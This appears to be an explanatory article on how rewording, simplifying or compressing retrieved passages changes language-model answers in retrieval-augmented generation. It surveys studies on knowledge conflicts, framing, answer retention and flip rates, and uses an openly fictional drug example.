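# How the wording of retrieved passages affects what language models answer

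## Retrieved passages and what counts as the same fact

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages of text and adds them to the input of a language model, which then answers a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. A model's training data doesn't include a company's private files or news published after training ends. According to the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), RAG has therefore become the default way to supply a model with outside knowledge.

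Retrieved passages are ordinary prose, and their writers could have put the same facts differently. A good system should give the same answer after some changes of wording but not after others. To tell them apart, one has to know how a passage reaches the model and how a rewording affects its content.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits a collection of documents into chunks and indexes them. Lewis and colleagues split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Splitting text at a fixed length, regardless of meaning, can put the sentence with a treatment's effect in one chunk and the sentence with the number of patients in the next.

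The system may rephrase a question before searching the index. Sparse search matches exact words, so it misses passages that express the question's meaning in different words. Dense search converts the question and passages into vectors (lists of numbers) and ranks the passages by how well their vectors match the question's. Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings. Another model may then re-sort the best candidates, and a further step may prune them or compress them into a summary. When this last step is used, the language model receives a reworded version of the text in the index.

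Next the system assembles the input. In *R³AG* (2026), a study of how to choose among search methods, the input began with an instruction to answer "based on the given document" and output nothing else, followed by the five top-ranked passages, each with a number and a title, and then the question. The model generates its answer from this single text, a word or part of a word at a time. In newer "agentic" systems, the model also decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, so one passage can influence which passages are retrieved later.

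Lewis and colleagues expressed their original design as a sum over the top-ranked passages:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and z is a passage. The factor p(z | x) is the weight that the search gives to the passage, and p(y | x, z) is the probability of the answer given the question and that passage. Most current systems put all the passages into one input instead of averaging over them, but the formula still shows two ways that wording can affect the answer. Rewording a passage can change its rank in the search, and it can change how the model answers once the passage is in the input. An experimenter who skips the search and puts a reworded passage directly in the input measures only the second effect.

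### Trained-in knowledge against the passage

A model that gets no passages can still produce a closed-book answer from what it learned in training. It keeps that knowledge when it is given passages, so the two can compete as sources for its answer. On one standard set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues gave the correct answer 11.8 percent of the time when no retrieved passage contained it. Some of those correct answers may have come from clues in the passages, but a system that could only copy would have scored zero.

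When a retrieved passage contradicts what a model learned in training, recent commercial models usually follow the passage. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. Many of the facts were obscure, and GPT-5.5 had answered only 62 percent of the questions correctly without a passage, so some of its false answers did not replace correct ones. But in a variant that reminded the model of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer just as often on the questions it had originally got right.

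The model was more likely to resist the false answer if it had already answered in an earlier turn of the conversation. GPT-5.5 then switched to the false answer for 94.6 percent of the least-known third of the facts and 71.0 percent of the best-known third. The instruction had an even larger effect. All five models in the study almost always adopted the false answer when told to use only the document. When they were told to rely on their own knowledge, with the same document in view, the rate ranged from 6 percent for GPT-5.5 to 71 percent for DeepSeek V3. The documents were single blunt sentences, mostly about films and books, and a real page of search results is messier.

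The amount of text around a claim also affects the answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 openly available models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. When they replaced the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the same falsehood, the probability of the false answer rose in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. The supporting detail may not be the only cause, because unrelated text also changed the answers in another test. When they inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question, the share of false answers from one older model, Pythia 2.8B, rose from 29 to 93 percent. In the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, similar filler often pushed the answer back towards the memorised capital. So a long and a short version of a passage may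 produce different answers for reasons that have little to do with their content.

*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes a model's choice between the input and its memory as arbitration, and reports that copying from the input is easier to induce than recall. This matters for studies of wording because a model may answer a question about a famous fact from memory, and the passage's wording will then seem harmless only because the model didn't use it. Using an invented finding avoids this problem because the model has no memory of it.

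### One finding in five wordings

Suppose a retrieved passage contains this sentence about a fictional drug: "In a five-year trial, lartovane lowered adults' risk of stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000." Here are five ways to rewrite it.

| Version | Wording | Keeps | Loses | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict paraphrase | "Lartovane reduced the risk of stroke among adults from 2 per 1,000 to 1 per 1,000 in a trial that ran for five years." | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
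| Relative risk | "In a five-year trial, lartovane halved adults' risk of stroke." | Direction, ratio, duration | Both risks, and so the absolute difference | No new fact, but a more striking verb |
| Hedged | "In a five-year trial, lartovane may have lowered adults' risk of stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000." | Both risks, duration | The firm claim that the drug worked | Doubt |
| Shortened | "In a five-year trial, lartovane lowered adults' risk of stroke to 1 in 1,000." | Direction, final risk, duration | The starting risk, and so the size of the effect | Nothing |
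| Named source | "According to the Halden Institute, lartovane lowered adults' risk of stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 in a five-year trial." | Both risks, duration | The writer's own backing for the claim | Who vouches for it |

Two passages are strict paraphrases only if each implies the other. The original implies the relative-risk version, but the relative-risk version doesn't imply the original. A reader can divide 1 by 2 and conclude that the risk halved, but can't work out the two risks from "halved". A fall from 200 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000 is also a halving, but ten people would then have to take the drug for one of them to avoid a stroke, compared with a thousand under the original figures. Favourable reports of clinical trials often exploit this kind of omission.

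The shortened version would fit a starting risk of 50 in 1,000 equally well, but a test that checked only for the string "1 in 1,000" would pass it as intact. Answer retention, the share of answer-bearing passages (those containing the correct answer) that still support it after rewriting, can be overstated in this way, because whether a passage has kept the answer depends on the question being asked.

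The hedge keeps the figures but weakens the claim. If the trial had 1,000 adults in each group, the groups would differ by a single stroke, and "may have lowered" would be more accurate than the original wording. If the trial was large and well run, the same words would understate the result. Either way, the hedged sentence makes a different claim from the original. Crediting the finding to an institute also leaves the figures unchanged, but it changes the grounds for believing them. How much it changes them depends on whether the Halden Institute is, say, a public health agency or the drug's manufacturer.

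### Equal descriptions and different emphasis

Researchers use "framing" for two things, which are separate in the table. In equivalence framing, if one description is true, the other must be too. In the classic case from psychology, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The other group had the same options worded as deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. In figures that Entman (1993), in *Framing*, quotes from Kahneman and Tversky's later account, 72 percent chose the certain option in the "saved" wording and 22 percent in the "die" wording.

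Emphasis framing brings different facts forward. Entman, a scholar of political communication, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular definition of a problem, its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. One of his examples is a survey about AIDS. A majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Those two questions are in no sense logically equal. Entman also insisted that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. (He counted the disease problem as an instance of his definition as well, so the line between the two kinds is not one he drew himself.)

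The relative-risk and shortened versions are emphasis framing by omission. The strict paraphrase is an equivalent description. The following sentence is also equivalent, since it and the original imply each other, but it makes the drug sound nearly useless: "In a five-year trial, lartovane raised adults' chance of avoiding a stroke from 998 in 1,000 to 999 in 1,000." Strict paraphrase therefore guarantees only that the logical content stays the same.

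### When the choice of words is itself evidence

The traditional view is that equivalent descriptions must lead to identical decisions, a principle known as description invariance. By that standard, a reasonable reader should treat the two stroke sentences alike, the people who switched programmes were irrational, and a model whose advice about lartovane changed would be irrational too.

The psychologists Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, reject the principle in that form because a speaker's choice of words can carry information. Suppose a speaker can use either of two logically equivalent descriptions, "A" or "B", and is more likely to use "A" when some background condition C holds than when it does not. Then, by Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence), hearing "A" raises the probability of C and hearing "B" lowers it. If C bears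 on the listener's decision, the listener would be foolish to ignore this evidence. On this view, people are obliged to respond identically to two descriptions only if they are "information equivalent", which "A" and "B" are not.

Sher and McKenzie argue that one of two statements, A and B, can carry more information than the other even when each implies the other. They accept that whatever follows from A also follows from B. But the listener also learns that the speaker said "A", which is a different fact from the speaker's having said "B".

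Speakers do behave this way when they describe simple proportions. In one experiment, people rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the outcome. When each colour had come up three times, 83 percent described the result in terms of black if black was the rarer colour on the die, but only 36 percent did so if it was the more common one. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected. By those figures, a listener who began with even odds on which colour was rarer should raise the probability that it was black to about 70 percent after hearing the result described in terms of black. Listeners pick up on such habits too. Participants who had just poured water from a full cup into an empty one were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full when an experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup" than when the request was for "a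 half-full cup".

By this argument, a writer who mentions the drug's stroke rate may be signalling that strokes were more common than one would expect, while a writer who mentions the 999 people who avoided a stroke may be signalling that the drug did well. Its proponents acknowledge that the argument justifies the direction in which people's judgements shift but does not show that the shift is the right size. For gambles like the disease problem, Sher and McKenzie write that they do not know whether the leaked information is important.

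A natural inference can also lead to a wrong answer. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people read a report that girls and boys perform equally well at maths, worded as "girls do just as well as boys" or the reverse. This wording implies that the second group sets the standard. Participants who were better at detecting such implications were more likely to name the second group as naturally more skilled, which supports Sher and McKenzie's account of how framing works. But the report contained evidence of equality, which did not support the conclusion these readers drew from its grammar.

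The wording of a retrieved passage conveys information beyond its literal content only if the writer's choice of words depends on something relevant, as it does when a doctor summarises a trial. If a script picks one of two paraphrases at random, each is equally probable whether or not the relevant fact holds, so the choice conveys nothing extra. Most controlled experiments on rewording resemble the script. A model has no way to detect this, and may respond to random wording as it would to a human author's. A shift in its answer therefore does not by itself show that it misunderstood the passage.

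### Which versions should change the answer

Elkins and Chun (2026) point out in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* that if two paraphrases might legitimately be read differently, different responses to them are not evidence of failure. The same caution applies to the flip rate, the share of questions whose answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right when only the passage's wording changes. Researchers have to decide beforehand what the correct response to each wording would be.

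The answers to some questions don't depend on anything the wording might reveal about the writer's outlook. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, gave six models from that period simple arithmetic comparisons and varied whether the prompt contained "more", "less" or "equal". The wrong answers were skewed towards whichever word was present. Since the quantities in the problem settled the answer, no inference about the writer could justify this skew. A question about the size of lartovane's effect is of this kind, whereas the writer's outlook is slightly relevant to "Is lartovane worth taking?"

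By this test, the strict paraphrase should not change the answer to either question. The "avoiding a stroke" sentence should not change the figures either. A slight change in the tone of the advice might be defensible if a person chose that wording, but would be hard to defend if a program chose it.

Given the relative-risk version, a model should still answer "yes" when asked whether the drug lowered the risk. If asked how large the effect was, it can say only that the risk halved, and it should add that the starting risk is missing. It should not recommend the drug more strongly, because this passage contains less evidence than the original. The same restraint applies to the shortened version, which supports even less because it gives the direction of the effect and the final risk but no ratio. A model that answered "from 2 in 1,000" from that version would have made the number up, even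 though the number is correct.

An answer based on the hedged version should give the same figures with less confidence, because the uncertainty is part of the passage's content. With the named source, the figures should also stay the same, but the answer may mention the Halden Institute and be more or less confident depending on what else is known about it. An unfamiliar name that merely sounds official is no good reason for the model to be more confident.

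## Rewording and shortening passages that contain a short answer

A strict paraphrase should not change the answer to a factual question. This is easiest to test with questions whose answer is a name, a date or a number, because wrong answers are easy to spot. Two studies have tested this on small open models, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, rewording every paragraph of the retrieved pages barely changed the models' accuracy. In the other, about 15 percent of one model's answers switched between right and wrong after a program simplified the passages' wording.

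### Fourteen versions of the same pages

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, kept the search results fixed and varied only the form in which the model received them. Their questions came from a version of Natural Questions, a standard collection of Google queries, that links each question to Wikipedia pages containing the answer. They began with 2,837 questions and dropped 446 with faulty links or faulty lists of accepted answers, leaving 2,391.

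For each question, they retrieved five whole Wikipedia pages. If none of the five was known to contain the answer, they replaced the fifth with one that was, which they had to do for 39 percent of the questions. This makes the search look better than it was, but it also means that when accuracy falls, the drop comes from the rewriting, not from a failed search.

They then made thirteen altered versions of every page. For the paraphrases, they had a larger model (Gemma 3 27B or Llama 3.3 70B) reword each paragraph and told it to keep all the information. For the bullet lists, the same two models broke each section into short statements that make sense on their own. The models also summarized each page in two ways, section by section and in at most 100 words aimed at the question.

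The remaining versions kept pieces of the original text. Two were snippets of about 100 words around the sentence that best matched the question. One used shared keywords to find that sentence, and the other used a scoring model. Three more versions came from compression methods set to keep about half the text. RECOMP keeps the sentences most relevant to the question, LLMLingua-2 deletes tokens that a classifier marks as unnecessary, and Selective-Context drops sentences to which a small language model assigns high probability.

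Four open models answered from each version, and a fifth, Qwen 2.5 32B, judged whether the answers were correct. The last four columns give the percentage of questions each model got right.

| Version of the pages | Length (% of original) | Answer retention (%) | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 98.6 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 73.9 |
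| Paraphrase by Gemma | 103.3 | 98.9 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 77.0 |
| Paraphrase by Llama | 105.3 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
| Bullet list by Gemma | 119.0 | 98.8 | 81.1 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 73.6 |
| Bullet list by Llama | 121.2 | 98.6 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| Section summaries by Gemma | 43.5 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Section summaries by Llama | 28.1 | 94.4 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 70.6 | 76.5 |
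| Question-focused summary by Gemma | 3.4 | 95.7 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 76.2 |
| Question-focused summary by Llama | 1.7 | 95.2 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 80.7 | 75.5 |
| RECOMP | 51.3 | 96.9 | 79.9 | 79.3 | 78.3 | 76.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 47.0 | 98.5 | 79.0 | 76.4 | 77.6 | 76.5 |
| Selective-Context | 51.3 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 67.3 | 68.8 | 71.0 |
| Snippet chosen by scoring model | 3.5 | 74.3 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 67.8 |
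| Snippet chosen by keywords | 3.6 | 52.8 | 60.7 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| No pages (closed-book) | – | – | 40.0 | 45.5 | 51.7 | 47.5 |

Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 81.3 percent on the original pages and 80.5 and 81.2 percent on the two paraphrased versions. Among the eight combinations of model and paraphrase, the only statistically significant change was an improvement for Mistral Nemo with Gemma's paraphrases.

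The bullet lists did about as well as the prose. *Dense X Retrieval* (2023) had earlier argued for a similar format, splitting documents into single statements, or propositions, so that search returns more relevant material per word. For the same number of retrieved words, propositions included the correct answer more often than sentences or passages did, especially within the first 100 to 200 words. Ross and colleagues held the search constant, so their comparison shows how well a model uses each format but could not detect that retrieval benefit.

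The keyword snippets did far worse. They kept the answer for only 52.8 percent of the pages that contained it, and Qwen's accuracy fell to 60.7 percent. Qwen scored 80.8 percent with Llama's question-focused summaries, which were half as long, so brevity didn't cause the drop. Llama wrote its summaries after reading the question and the whole page, whereas the keyword method often picked the wrong sentence.

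A weak summariser loses this advantage. When Ross and colleagues had Gemma models of different sizes write the question-focused summaries, Qwen scored 77.6 percent with summaries from the 12-billion-parameter model and 47 percent with those from the 270-million-parameter model, not far above its closed-book score. Writing good summaries is also slow. The large models took about 59 seconds per question, while the answering models needed about 9 seconds to start replying from the original pages.

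### How much answer retention explains

Ross and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends mainly on whether the rewritten passages keep the answer, and that wording, structure and length matter little when retention is high. The table largely supports this for three of the four models. Their accuracy stayed within about four points of the original with every version that kept the answer in at least 95 percent of pages. When retention was equal, the models also showed no preference for machine-written text.

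Accuracy fell less than retention did. With keyword snippets, retention fell 46 points, but Qwen's accuracy fell only 21 points. Qwen could answer 40 percent of the questions from memory, and the other four pages sometimes contained the answer too.

Some differences in accuracy remain when retention is equal. The two question-focused summaries kept the answer about equally often, yet Qwen's accuracy was 3.3 points higher with Llama's. Gemma 3 12B lost 4.2 points on LLMLingua-2's output, which is broken and ungrammatical but still contained the answer in 98.5 percent of pages. Most oddly, Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.4 points on Llama's section summaries, although retention had dropped by only 4.2. Retention therefore accounts for the large falls in accuracy, but wording may also have smaller effects.

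Ross and colleagues also did not control retention, as they acknowledge. Each method produced its own retention rate, so below 95 percent they cannot separate the effect of losing the answer from the effect of changing the text. RECOMP's figure may overstate its performance, because its developers trained its relevance scorer on Natural Questions.

Mistral Nemo doesn't fit the pattern. It answered 84.8 percent of questions correctly when given only the answer-bearing page, but 73.9 percent when given all five pages. With five copies of the answer-bearing page it scored 80.8 percent, so extra length or repetition lowered its accuracy by 4 points and the other pages lowered it by a further 7. Most of the shortened versions raised its accuracy, even some that had lost answers. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's paraphrases were slightly longer than the originals and also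 raised its accuracy. Ross and colleagues do not identify the cause.

### When the answer survives but the passage no longer supports it

The retention measure adapts an idea from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines a question and its retrieved text as having sufficient context if some plausible answer exists given the information in the text. One can judge this without knowing the correct answer, and text that supports a wrong answer can still qualify. Entailment is a narrower test of whether the text implies one particular answer.

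Checking whether a passage contains the answer's words is different from checking whether it gives enough information to answer the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient, although the word "France" doesn't appear. On 115 deliberately difficult, hand-labelled examples, Joren and colleagues found that checking for the correct answer's words gave the right label 81 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro given one worked example.

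They also tested models of that period with sufficient and insufficient context. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient. When it was insufficient, leading models still answered correctly 35 to 62 percent of the time, depending on the model and question set, by recalling the answer, guessing between two options or supplying a missing link. This is another reason to expect accuracy to fall less than retention. But the models also often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined, so a summary that drops the answer may well lead to an invented one.

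Ross and colleagues define answer retention in a way that is close to sufficiency, but they instruct the judging model to check only whether an accepted answer appears in the document, exactly or in an equivalent form. This check has the same weakness as searching the shortened lartovane sentence for "1 in 1,000". The judge may also be unreliable. It found the answer in 99.2 percent of Llama's paraphrases but only 98.6 percent of the originals, so either it missed some answers in the originals or Llama added answers while paraphrasing.

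This looseness probably does little harm for single-fact questions answered from whole pages. It matters more when the answer depends on two linked facts. *Relevant but Incomplete* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a compressed text that mentions Tim DuBois and states that Southwest City is in McDonald County. The compressor deleted the sentence saying that DuBois was born in Southwest City, so the text still contains the answer, McDonald County, but no longer connects it to him.

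Hu and colleagues call this referential dangling. They compressed the source texts for 184 two-step questions to 30 percent of their length with six methods, including LLMLingua-2 and Selective-Context, and found dangling rates of 32 to 60 percent. They detected dangling by counting shared words, which is crude, but when they checked 40 flagged cases by hand, the missing paragraph was necessary in 38.

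Restoring the missing paragraph, while removing irrelevant ones to keep the length the same, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the affected questions by 29 to 34 points. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, was still 8.8 points less accurate on one set of harder questions when given the compressed text than when given text that kept both supporting paragraphs. A high retention score on single-fact questions therefore doesn't guarantee that a compressor is safe for questions that take two steps.

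Some systems compress passages into vectors instead of shorter text, so people can't read the compressed version to check what it kept. *When Less is More* (2026) reports that larger compressors of this kind are more likely to replace an unusual fact with an expected one, for example by changing a white strawberry to a red one.

### Counting the answers that change

The other study approached the problem one answer at a time. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, built a testing framework named SURE. They chose 1,000 factual questions, half of which Mistral-7B could answer closed-book, and retrieved 100 short Wikipedia passages for each. Then they altered the passages in five ways:

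- **Style:** a model rewrote the passage in simpler or more complex language.
- **Source:** a model paraphrased it. The paraphraser was either Llama 3.1 70B or the same model that would answer the question.
- **Logic:** the sentences appeared in reverse order, in random order or in an order that a model preferred.
- **Format:** the passage appeared as JSON, HTML, YAML or Markdown, which are common ways of marking up text and data.
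- **Metadata:** the page's code contained a date or a web address.

To keep the meaning constant, they discarded a pair unless a language model judged that the original passage implied the altered one and vice versa. This two-way entailment is the definition of a strict paraphrase. They also compared the strings to check that rewriting had neither removed nor added a correct answer.

The answering model saw one passage at a time. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, let y be the answer from the original passage and ŷ the answer from the altered passage. For each pair i out of N,

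Cᵢ = Y(yᵢ) − Y(ŷᵢ)

Cᵢ is 0 if the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, 1 if it turned from right to wrong, and −1 if it turned from wrong to right. The three measures are the shares of pairs with each value:

Robustness rate = (1/N) Σ 1[Cᵢ = 0]

Lose rate = (1/N) Σ 1[Cᵢ = 1]

Win rate = (1/N) Σ 1[Cᵢ = −1]

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The flip rate is the lose rate plus the win rate, and the change in accuracy is the win rate minus the lose rate.

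Simplifying the language of passages that contained the answer changed many of Mistral-7B's answers but had little effect on its accuracy. On questions the model could answer closed-book, about 569 of 7,766 pairs went from right to wrong (a lose rate of 7.33 percent) and about 596 went from wrong to right (a win rate of 7.67 percent). These 1,165 changes made up 15 percent of all the answers, while accuracy rose from 73.02 to 73.37 percent, a net gain of 27 correct answers. About a tenth of the answers that had been right became wrong, and more than a quarter of those that had been wrong became right.

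Other changes to the same kind of passage gave these results, again for Mistral-7B:

| Change to the passage | Turned wrong (%) | Turned right (%) | Flip rate (%) | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler language | 7.33 | 7.67 | 15.0 | 73.02 → 73.37 |
| More complex language | 6.05 | 6.53 | 12.6 | 73.02 → 73.50 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3.1 70B | 5.91 | 6.47 | 12.4 | 71.81 → 72.36 |
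| Sentences in reverse order | 5.44 | 5.22 | 10.7 | 69.91 → 69.69 |
| HTML | 9.30 | 3.67 | 13.0 | 70.81 → 65.18 |
| Markdown | 3.98 | 3.53 | 7.5 | 70.81 → 70.36 |
| Early date in the page's code | 2.62 | 2.48 | 5.1 | 65.04 → 64.90 |

In most rows the gains and losses nearly cancel. HTML is the exception, and it lowered accuracy even more for Llama 3.1 8B, from 63.91 to 55.75 percent.

The 7,766 pairs behind these rates come from at most 500 questions, each with several passages, so they aren't independent tests. A high robustness rate also doesn't mean the answers are good. When the answer was in neither Mistral-7B's own knowledge nor the passage, the robustness rate was about 99 percent because the model was wrong both times.

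With simplified passages, Mistral-7B's flip rate was only slightly lower on questions it could answer closed-book (15 percent) than on those it could not (17 percent).

### Stable accuracy and unstable answers

Ross and colleagues report how many answers were right with each version, while SURE's rates measure how many answers changed. Both sets of results can be true, because accuracy can stay at 81 percent even when the model answers different questions correctly.

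Ross and colleagues don't report flip rates for their paraphrases, but their significance test implies a minimum for one of them. They used McNemar's test, which ignores unchanged answers and checks whether more flips went in one direction than chance would explain. With Gemma's paraphrases, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 80.6 to 79.4 percent, a net loss of about 28 questions. If only 100 answers had flipped, 64 would have turned wrong and 36 right, a clearly significant imbalance. The test found no significant difference, so about 175 or more answers must have flipped. At least 7 percent of the model's answers therefore changed between right and wrong, although its accuracy fell by little more than one point.

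Gains and losses in accuracy also partly cancel out when a compressor shortens the text. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models on identical RECOMP output for 500 questions, most of which need two linked facts. Compression corrected 19.1 percent of all answers and spoiled 35.7 percent of those that had been right. Average accuracy rose by 7.4 points. These figures imply that about 31 percent of all answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Some of these changes may be differences in phrasing, because the scoring accepted only exact matches.

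The effect of compression also varied between models around this average. The model that scored lowest on the full text gained 23.8 points from compression, while the one that scored highest lost 0.2. A company that compared the two only on compressed text would have missed most of the better model's advantage on the full text.

### Other explanations for the flips

The two main studies differ in more than what they counted, and some of those differences may affect how often answers really flip.

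Ross and colleagues gave the model five whole pages, in which the answer could appear several times. In SURE, the model had a single passage of about 100 words, so one awkward sentence could matter more. Repetition probably makes the answer more stable, but neither study counted flips while varying the number of passages.

Model size can't explain the contrast, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy changed by 0.2 points when Ross and colleagues paraphrased the pages. With the Llama-written paraphrases in SURE, its accuracy on known questions rose by 1.8 points, while 13.6 percent of its answers flipped.

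SURE's entailment filter is weaker than its description suggests. The judging model was told to reply "entailment" if the two texts "are paraphrases", so it was asked nearly the same question again when their order was swapped. A paraphrase that dropped a small qualification could have passed. But lost content should mostly turn right answers wrong, and in these tests slightly more answers turned from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Reversing the order of the sentences also flipped 10.7 percent of answers without changing the wording of any sentence, though it may have separated some pronouns from the names they referred to.

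SURE counted an answer as correct if it contained an accepted string, so a model that switched to another form of a name could appear to flip between right and wrong. Yang and colleagues rescored a second set of questions with a judging model. For style changes, Mistral-7B's robustness rate rose from 88.0 to 90.5 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 87.5 to 85.0 percent. String matching doesn't seem to have consistently inflated the number of flips.

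**Rerun variation.** Neither study reports how often an answer changed when the researchers reran the identical input. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Ross and colleagues set it to 0, and Yang and colleagues set it to 0.1, which leaves a little room for chance.

SURE's own results suggest a limit on how many flips are due to chance. Any variation between reruns would affect every comparison, even when the passage hardly changed. Adding a date to a page's code flipped 5.1 percent of Mistral-7B's answers and as few as 4.1 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's. If answers from plain-text passages are about as stable, chance accounts for at most about a third of the 15 percent flip rate for simplified language.

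A later step in the study in effect repeated the test by accident. Yang and colleagues collected pairs on which both small models had flipped, then reported how Llama 3.1 8B did on those pairs. Its robustness rate was 10 percent on the style changes, so nearly all of those flips happened again, but 94 percent on the metadata changes, so hardly any of those did. If they selected both groups in the same way, most of the metadata flips were due to chance and most of the style flips were not.

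### Larger models and reasoning

Yang and colleagues turned that collection of failures into SURE's smaller benchmark, with 100 pairs for each type of change, and used it to test larger models. Because the benchmark contains only cases on which two small models failed, it can show how other models handle those cases but not how common the problem is. Llama 3.1 8B's robustness rate for changes of style was 10 percent on this benchmark, compared with between 83 and 86 percent on the full set of answer-bearing passages for questions it could already answer.

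Most of the larger models were robust. DeepSeek-V3's robustness rates ranged from 93.6 to 96.5 percent across the five types of change. GPT-4o did well overall, but its rate fell to 89 percent when the page's code gave a Twitter address as the source. Qwen2.5-72B was less robust, at 78.5 percent for style and 76.0 percent for paraphrases. Within the Qwen2.5 family, robustness generally rose from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, then fell at 72 billion for style, paraphrase and sentence order.

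Rates were generally lower when the model reasoned before answering. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, had lower rates than V3 for all five types, including 84.5 percent for style compared with V3's 96.5 percent. Yang and colleagues also tried Chain-of-Note, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning about the passages before it answers. With it, Qwen2.5-72B's rate for changes in sentence order dropped from 88.6 to 66.7 percent, and only its rate for paraphrases improved. The lack of reruns matters most here, because random variation has more opportunities to change the answer during a long chain of reasoning. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

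A second benchmark gives a better idea of how often answers flip, because Yang and colleagues drew its pairs at random. It used trivia questions and web pages found through Bing. Changes of style flipped about 12 percent of answers from both Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Paraphrases flipped about 6 percent, and metadata changes 1 to 3 percent.

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, tested nine models, including GPT-4.1, on 6,000 questions about financial, economic and policy documents. They conclude that changes to documents are the weakest point of RAG systems, whatever the model. GPT-4.1 scored 0.438 out of 1 for robustness to changed documents and 0.645 for changed questions. Across the nine models, scores for changed documents ranged from 0.363 for GPT-4.1-nano to 0.506 for Llama 3.1 70B.

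These scores reflect more than wording, and they are often too low for wording alone to explain. They combine results on passages that a model translated into another language and back, passages from which the researchers had deleted the answer, and real search results. When the answer was missing, a model counted as robust if it gave the correct answer from memory or, if it couldn't, said that the information wasn't there. But the instructions were to answer strictly from the passages and to reply "no such info" if they were unrelated to the question. A model that followed these instructions could therefore lose marks on questions it could answer from memory.

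Zeng and colleagues report that every kind of document change, including back-translation, significantly lowered robustness. This agrees with SURE, but the combined score doesn't show how much of the drop came from wording, and back-translation can itself lose details.

### Attention and training on paired passages

Yang and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, to see what happens inside a model when its answer flips. They took 50 stable answers, 50 that went from wrong to right and 50 that went from right to wrong, and compared attention from the end of the question to the answer in the original and altered passages. The average shift was 0.000065 for the stable answers, 0.000099 for those that became right and 0.000115 for those that became wrong.

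The difference between stable and changed answers was only just significant (p = 0.046). Yang and colleagues point out that attention to the answer fell by about 6 percent when answers turned wrong. It also fell by about 5 percent in the stable group, so a drop in attention can't distinguish the two groups.

Training had a much clearer effect. Yang and colleagues made more than 30,000 training examples for Llama 3.1 8B from cases in which a model had answered correctly from one version of a passage and incorrectly from the other. With both versions, the model learned to produce the correct answer in supervised fine-tuning and to prefer it to the incorrect one in direct preference optimisation.

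On the benchmark of selected failures, both methods raised the robustness rate for style from 10 to 96.5 percent, a starting rate that was so low only because of the selection. On the randomly drawn web pages, fine-tuning raised the rate from 87.5 to 88.5 percent and preference training raised it to 94.5. Preference training raised the rate for all five types, while fine-tuning slightly lowered it for paraphrases, from 93.5 to 91.5 percent. The gains carried over to new questions and sources mainly with preference training.

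Yang and colleagues report these results as robustness rates, which give a model the same credit for two wrong answers as for two right ones. Because they trained the model to give correct answers, its accuracy probably also rose, but anyone adopting the method should measure accuracy separately.

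## Changing the question, the choice of passages or their order

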